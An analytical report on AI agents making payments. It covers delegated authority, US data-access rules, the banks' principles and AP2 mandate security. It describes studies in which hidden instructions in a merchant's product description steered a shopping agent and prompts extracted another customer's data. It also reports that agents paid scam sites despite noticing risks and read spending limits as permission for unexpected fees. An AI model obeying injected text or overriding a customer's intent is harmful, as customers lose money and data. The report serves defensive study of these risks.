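A company needs to limit both its employees and its agents, and an agent shouldn't gain powers that the employee who set it up doesn't have. Blackburn and colleagues illustrate this with an invented company, Acme, whose finance director, Jane, can approve payments of up to $100,000, though a second person must also approve those above $25,000. Acme lets her authorize an AI agent to pay approved cloud-computing suppliers up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. The agent can't pass this power on.

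The agent pays a routine $3,800 invoice without asking anyone. Later, two $4,000 invoices arrive together when only $5,000 of the monthly limit remains, so the system reserves money for one and refuses the other. The agent then proposes paying $50,000 to a new supplier, which Jane and a second person must both approve. Their approval covers only that payment, so the agent's own limit for the next invoice is still $5,000.

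The agent prepares a payment, and conventional software checks the company's current rules before issuing a single-use credential for that payment only. The agent never receives the company's bank password or account keys. If the company reduces or withdraws the agent's authority in the morning, any afternoon payment that the new rules no longer allow should fail.

*Provable Authority* demonstrates its system only with the Acme example and reports no tests of how quickly the system processes payments, how often it wrongly refuses them or how well it withstands attacks. The case for reserving money doesn't depend on such tests, because the problem and the remedy follow from the order of the steps. But the paper lacks the evidence needed to support its broader proposal that banks, processors and suppliers could all rely on the same record of a company's permissions.

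Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that not all existing bank transfer and card payment systems accept ChainIT's credentials, so a bank or processor would have to add a check before releasing the money. They also list risks that would remain, such as an authorized employee approving a fake invoice or an attacker taking over the genuine agent.

A company also has a legal reason to set its agent's limits with the bank, because Article 4A's protection for written restrictions doesn't cover limits that only the agent provider knows about.

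### Read-only access and section 1033

Large American banks now mostly offer outside agents read-only access, which prevents an agent from moving money. But the agent can still read account records that may reveal a customer's salary, medical bills and debts, and a prompt injection could cause it to disclose them.

Section 1033 of the US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires financial companies to give consumers information about their accounts on request. The act defines a consumer to include an agent or representative acting for an individual. In October 2024 the CFPB issued a rule to implement the section, which required banks to share data for free with outside companies that a customer had authorized. Those companies had to renew the authorization every year.

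A Kentucky bank and two banking trade groups sued the CFPB over the rule. In August 2025 the bureau began reconsidering it, asking who can act as a consumer's representative and whether banks should be able to charge for access. In October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing the rule until the reconsideration was complete. The order left banks largely free to choose which companies to give access and on what terms.

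Even if the 2024 rule took full effect, it wouldn't entitle an AI agent to make payments. It covers the information needed to start a payment, such as an account number or a substitute for one. A company could use that information to request money from the account through the automated clearing house, but the rule doesn't require the bank to enforce a $500 limit or to accept the agent's instruction to send money. In Britain and the EU, banks must accept payment orders from licensed payment-initiation services.

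The banks that restricted agents in October didn't announce an agreed way for agents to make payments. Until they do, a customer could open a separate account with its own login and no overdraft, put $500 in it, and let the agent use only that account, if the bank allows this. Robinhood's separate account for agents works on the same principle. The customer could still lose the $500, but the agent couldn't access her savings.

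### The six banks' principles

On 22 September 2026, six banks published principles for purchases by AI agents. They were Bank of America and Capital One in the United States, NatWest in Britain, ING in the Netherlands, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, and ASB in New Zealand. The banks said that they wanted to enable such purchases but that the technology was advancing faster than standards and consumer protections, according to a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026).

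They identified two risks that limited access could reduce. Agents may ask for a customer's card details and type them directly into websites, or may steer her towards payment methods that protect her less. The banks plan to discuss several proposals with policymakers:

- Agents' involvement in a transaction should be disclosed.
- Agents' decisions should be more transparent.
- Customers' data should have safeguards.
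- Customers and merchants should be free to choose which AI services they use, and different systems should work together.

PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) reports that the banks also want an auditable record that begins with what the customer asked the agent to do. Delegated access would supply the bank's part of that record, but the agent provider would have to supply the customer's conversation with the agent.

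These proposals don't create a connection that an agent can use. Pizzolato (2026) notes in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* that financial technology and payment companies are already moving ahead. The principle of free choice also fits poorly with Bank of America's decision, three weeks later, to limit outside agents' access to deposits. The bank can fairly say that the principles concern shopping and that its restriction is temporary. But customers will have little choice of agents if each bank admits only a few.

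Munday asks whether a central body should require identification for agents in payments, much as existing rules require firms to identify their customers. That would give providers one standard to meet, though a bank could still decide how much money to let those providers' agents move.

### When to ask the customer

Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account. This would catch many mistakes, and customers may welcome it, because NatWest's *Agentic payments* reports research showing that they want visibility and control. But a customer who must approve every payment has delegated only the work of preparing it. Blackburn and colleagues argue that requiring confirmation every time "would make the delegation meaningless".

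People who receive too many requests can also start approving them by reflex. South warns of this "consent fatigue" but gives no measurements. There is some evidence from phone apps. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions an app requested during installation. That figure doesn't carry over directly to banking, because people may look more closely at a request to pay $300 than at a request to install a game.

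Attackers can exploit fatigue too. In 2022, a hacker who had a contractor's password for Uber's systems kept triggering login requests until the contractor accepted one. A bank should therefore limit how often an agent can ask for approval and treat a burst of requests as a warning sign.

It is better for the bank to ask the customer only about payments that are unusual or hard to reverse. Suppose an agent makes 40 payments a month, and 36 are for normal amounts to payees the customer has paid before. If the bank asks only about the other four, she has time to read each request. An attacker could avoid these requests by keeping each payment small, but the monthly limit would still cap the loss.

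The right threshold for requiring the customer's approval depends on what the agent does. Approving every payment is a small burden if the agent pays three bills a month, but it defeats the purpose of using an agent if the agent buys groceries every few days. The bank could let the customer choose an amount below which it won't ask for approval. It should be more reluctant to let her turn off approval for new payees, because a thief usually needs to send the money to an account she has never paid.

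## What agent credentials fail to prove

Suppose a shop recognizes an AI agent's signature, and the customer's mandate for a laptop passes every check. The payment can still be wrong in four ways:

- A thief has copied a key and is signing as the genuine agent.
- The agent has already bought a laptop under the mandate and now buys another, or someone sends the mandate to a shop it wasn't meant for.
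- A web page deceived the agent about what to buy or whom to pay, before anyone signed the order.
- The mandate doesn't describe what the customer wanted, and she approved it without noticing.

Better credentials can help a lot against theft and reuse, but much less against deception and misunderstanding, because the last two happen before there is anything to sign.

### Credentials in the wrong hands

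A thief who copies an absent customer's mandate can't use it without the agent's private key. If an agent provider signs mandates for its customers, its key is more valuable because it is used to certify all of their approvals. AP2's *Agent Authorization* requires the provider to keep this key away from the AI agent and to use it only through the screen where customers approve their mandates. Otherwise an attacker who misled the agent could get it to sign a mandate that no customer had seen, and the shop couldn't tell.

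The Cloud Security Alliance's *Secure Use of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* lists forged mandates and coerced agents among the protocol's weaknesses and proposes managing keys in secure hardware. Secure hardware makes a key hard to copy, but an attacker who controls the machine may still be able to request signatures from the hardware.

An attacker may also be able to get customers' data without any key. *Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Gupta, 2026) built a working shopping system on AP2 and tested whether a dishonest user could use prompts to make it reveal another customer's data. The system exposed the data in 2 of 10 attempts and partly tried to retrieve it in 3 more. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be from 3% to 56%.

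The signatures couldn't prevent this, because an AI model's output determined whose data was fetched. The remedy is ordinary access control, in which conventional software checks which account the user has logged in to before releasing any data, regardless of the model's output.

### One mandate, two laptops

A customer's mandate allows one laptop, from either Laptop World or Notebook Barn. The agent orders from Laptop World, but the confirmation gets lost, so the agent assumes the order failed and buys from Notebook Barn. Each shop sees a valid mandate and an acceptable laptop, and the customer ends up with two. This can happen without a criminal, because software often retries when it gets no answer. A criminal could also copy a mandate from a company's logs and submit it again.

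In February 2026, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, proposed a checkpoint between the agent and the shop. All four of them work at eBay. The checkpoint adds two checks to the usual ones on the signature and expiry date:

1. Each mandate carries a one-time value, and the checkpoint refuses any mandate whose value it has already recorded.
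2. The signature covers a digest of the task, the agent, the merchant and the permitted action. The checkpoint recomputes the digest from the request it has received and refuses the request if the two differ.

The researchers tested the checks separately and together, using simulated agents and a mock merchant:

| Checks added | Someone repeats the same request | Someone moves the mandate to another task or shop |
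|---|---|---|
| None | Missed | Missed |
| Single use | Caught | Missed |
| Matching context | Missed | Caught |
| Both | Caught | Caught |

With both checks, the checkpoint caught every attack and raised no false alarms. Processing took just under 4 milliseconds on average, even at 10,000 transactions a second. Checking the signature, which a shop or wallet has to do anyway, took about 2.5 milliseconds of that, so the new checks added only about 1.2 milliseconds.

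The attacks tested were the kinds that the checks rule out by design, so the perfect score is less impressive than it looks. The low cost is the more useful result, though it comes from a simulation.

The design also doesn't fit every purchase. In the researchers' example, the checkpoint accepts a mandate for only 60 seconds and then deletes the mandate's one-time value. That works for an order signed at the moment of purchase, but not for a mandate signed on Monday for a purchase on Thursday. And if Laptop World and Notebook Barn each ran their own checkpoint, neither would have a record of the other's sale.

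Version 0.2 of AP2, which Google released two months after the study, solves part of the problem by tying each payment to one signed order. According to the documentation for UCP, the shopping protocol that works with AP2, this protects against reused tokens and altered amounts.

AP2 also forbids an agent to reuse an open mandate until it receives a signed rejection of its previous attempt. In the laptop example, a lost confirmation isn't a rejection, so the agent would have to wait. But the agent's own software has to enforce this rule. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests that conventional code check each new order before the agent's key signs it. The verification rules for shops and wallets don't include a check for earlier use of the mandate.

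Version 0.2 should therefore prevent accidental repeats if the developer builds the agent properly, but a thief with the agent's key could ignore the rule. Under AP2, a wallet is supposed to store the payment receipts, so it could prevent most of these repeat purchases by refusing any single-purchase mandate it has already honored. An agent that uses two wallets could still buy twice, unless the wallets share a register like the one EMVCo has proposed.

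### Agents deceived before anyone signs

Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't stop a genuine agent that someone has manipulated. Debi and colleagues' other experiment shows why. They asked their system, whose four AI agents all ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, for outdoor basketball shoes. A simulated dishonest merchant hid instructions in a product description but had no access to keys, signatures or payment details.

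The system never put an irrelevant product first in ten trials with ordinary descriptions, but it put the merchant's product first in all ten trials with the hidden instructions. Six of those rankings clearly contradicted the customer's requirements, such as her preferred brand. In the other four, the product partly matched her request, so it is less certain that the instructions were responsible.

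The mandates remained cryptographically valid throughout. The signatures would have stopped the merchant from changing the shoes or the price after the customer approved the order, but they did not show her that someone had rigged the list. Stronger signatures would have made no difference because the attack was complete before the signing began.

The success rate is less informative. The experiment covered one request and one model, which newer models have since replaced. It also measured which product ranked first, not what the customer bought. In this version of AP2, she was present and could have rejected the shoes when she saw the final order.

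Scam websites can still deceive newer models. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and 53 legitimate ones, and gave agents ordinary tasks to carry out on them. An agent counted as deceived if it took the last step the scam needed, such as paying. The best of the six models, GPT-5.6 Luna, was deceived on 11% of the scam sites, and the worst, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on 35%. Several of the six, including Claude Haiku 5.5, are their makers' smaller and cheaper models, so the strongest agents may do better.

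The agents went ahead in 28% of scams that asked for a payment, but in only 2% of those that asked for login details, card details or access to a crypto wallet. The rate was 31% for shops that take the money and never deliver, as in case C.

In 45% of the cases where an agent fell for a scam, it had mentioned a specific risk on the site before going ahead. One agent questioned paying a rental deposit to a private owner, then sent $150 even though the site stated that the deposit wouldn't count toward the rent. When asked directly whether a site was a scam, the agents identified 97% of the scam sites.

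Agents that went ahead despite a concern usually cited the customer's request as their reason. Some treated a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees, as if "spend at most $500" made any charge below $500 acceptable. Other agents read the same kind of request as a reason to stop. Having an explicit budget had no clear link to going ahead after a concern, so budgets don't seem to make agents reckless in general. But an agent can still misread a limit as permission, and a mandate that contains only the limit won't correct that mistake.

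In the three models tested, a one-sentence warning that some websites might be scams cut the success rate of scams by 24 percentage points. It also cut the rate of completed purchases on legitimate sites by 3 points. Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible made almost no difference.

These figures don't measure how often purchases go wrong, because the agents started on the scam sites and the test didn't measure how often they would find such sites themselves. Every site also had a warning sign visible before the last step, which was added for the test on about half the sites. Real scams may hide the problem until after payment. The test had no human comparison group, so it doesn't show whether customers would have done better than the agents.

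Agents did worse in older tests that used a different kind of trick. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, Shi, Fang and Chen (2026) gave agents 45 shopping tasks, then added an unwanted donation to the cart or raised the total by 20%. With only a general warning that websites might be untrustworthy, all five models accepted both changes every time they reached that stage. When the instructions specified what to check, the models accepted the donation in 11% to 27% of cases but still accepted the higher total in 75% to 100%. The models included GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so these rates don't describe current models.

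A mandate would catch some of these overcharges even if the agent didn't. Adding 20% to the price of a $480 laptop brings it to $576, which the wallet would refuse because it exceeds the $500 limit, but a $400 laptop would come to $480, which is within the limit.

### Wrong instructions and missing terms

A mandate protects a customer only to the extent that she can judge what she is approving. Suppose she wants a laptop for editing video, and the agent lists a model that is too slow. She doesn't know much about laptops, so she approves it. The signatures, order and receipts all match, even though she has the wrong laptop.

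Even a well-written mandate is hard for an agent to follow if the merchant doesn't publish its terms. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, October 2026) reports a benchmark that tests merchants' websites instead of agents. It checks whether an agent can read the site, whether the published terms are enough to determine whether an offer meets the customer's requirements, and what evidence of those terms would remain afterward. The researchers all work for Evolutionairy AI.

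One study examined 555 sites of companies that two payment processors had named as clients. It used two automated visitors, a simple program and a browser, and 18.9% of the home pages were unreadable to both. The visitors identified themselves but carried no signature, so the result doesn't show whether an agent credential would have got them in.

The researchers then studied four large merchants in depth: an airline, a resort, a subscription service and a hotel. Each merchant's published terms left either the total price or the refund terms unclear. The resort, for example, gave a nightly rate that included a mandatory charge but didn't mention tax.

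Where a term was clear, the only evidence of it before purchase was the agent's own record of the page. None of the four merchants supplied a signed offer at that stage. The researchers explain how much each kind of evidence could prove:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own record | What the agent reports having seen | That the shop really displayed it |
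| An offer signed by the shop | The terms the shop committed to | That the shop's claims are true |
| A copy of the page made by an independent witness | What the shop displayed at a given time | That the shop kept its promises |
| The payment processor's record | The amount, the seller and the time | The terms the agent accepted |

The assessment stopped before checkout, so it couldn't show what evidence a completed purchase would have added.

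A larger automated test covered 330 merchants with online stores, nearly all of them retailers. The software could work out the full price, including tax and shipping, at only 18 of them. Tax prevented this at 137 merchants and shipping at 41, and the results for the rest were inconclusive. In a sample of the software's verdicts on terms, only 62% matched an AI model's audit, which classed most of the errors as too strict, so the true number of clear prices may be higher than 18. A commercial partner of the company supplied 240 of the merchants, so the sample may not represent shops in general.

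AP2 would largely solve the problem for prices, because the shop signs an order with the total before anyone pays. If tax brings the $480 laptop to $518, the wallet will refuse the purchase. Whether AP2 solves the problem for returns depends on the shop, because the protocol doesn't specify what the signed order must contain. A customer who wants two weeks to return the laptop needs that promise in the order, not just on a web page that the shop can change.

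### What signatures still settle

Supporters of mandates can reply that signatures don't have to prevent every mistake to be useful. According to UCP's documentation, both sides get proof of exactly what the shop offered and what they agreed to. PayPal says AP2's audit trails provide verifiable evidence for resolving disputes, and it places accountability on the user, the merchant or the issuer instead of the agent.

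This reply is right about many disputes, because without signatures each party could blame all the others. If the agent overspends, the records show whether the wallet failed to enforce the customer's limit or the mandate itself was wrong. If the mandate was wrong, the dispute is between the customer and the agent provider. Because the order is signed, the shop can't claim that she agreed to a different laptop, and she can't deny that her key signed it.

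The records are much weaker evidence of deception. In the shoe experiment, the signed order would identify the merchant and product for an investigator, but AP2's mandates and receipts don't preserve the product description that misled the agent. If the merchant deletes the hidden text, the only copy may be in the agent's logs, which the merchant can dispute.

A valid signature can also hurt a customer whose agent was deceived, because the shop can present it as proof that she agreed. Courts and banks should treat the signature as strong evidence of what she approved but weak evidence that the agent chose honestly on her behalf.

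### Which remedies fit which failures

| Failure | What better credentials can do | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| A thief has a key | Make the key hard to copy and quick to cancel | A spending limit that caps the loss until someone notices |
| Someone reuses a mandate | Prevent nearly all of it, if wallets record each use | Software that waits for an answer before it retries |
| A page deceives the agent | Restrict payments to sellers the customer already trusts | More skeptical agents, low limits, and refunds or insurance |
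| The mandate is wrong | Show the customer the exact terms before she signs | Agents that ask better questions, and easy returns |

Agents might become more skeptical if they had to assess each site before paying, since they recognize most scams when asked. But in the ScamWorld test, they also wrongly called about 4% of the legitimate sites scams. If one shop in a thousand were fraudulent, an agent that assessed every shop would raise about 40 false alarms for each real scam. It would make more sense to require the assessment only for unfamiliar sellers, and to have the agent ask the customer when it has doubts.

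Limits on an agent's running total of spending cap the loss even when the agent is completely fooled, but someone still has to bear the loss of the $480 paid to a fake shop.

One way to avoid the loss is to delay the payment. Goenka, Pathak and Asthana (2026), in *TessPay*, point out that AP2 doesn't check whether the seller has completed the task before the seller is paid. They propose holding the money until someone proves that it has. This would stop a fake shop that never ships anything. It would work less well against one that ships worthless goods, because a delivery record proves only that a parcel arrived. Honest shops would also have to wait longer for their money. Credit card customers already have similar protection through the dispute process.

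Insurance could cover the remaining losses, and its cost depends heavily on how often agents encounter scams. Suppose an agent begins one purchase in a thousand at a fraudulent site, pays in 28% of those cases, and loses $480 each time. The average loss is about 13 cents per purchase, which a provider could easily cover. If criminals learn to attract agents and one purchase in fifty begins at a fraudulent site, the average loss rises to about $2.70.

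An insurer would also have to worry about many losses at once. Customers may not all fall for the same trick themselves, but thousands of them may use the same AI model, and a page that deceives it once may deceive it for all of them. The insurer would therefore want low spending limits and a way to stop every copy of the agent from paying a seller as soon as the first complaints arrive.
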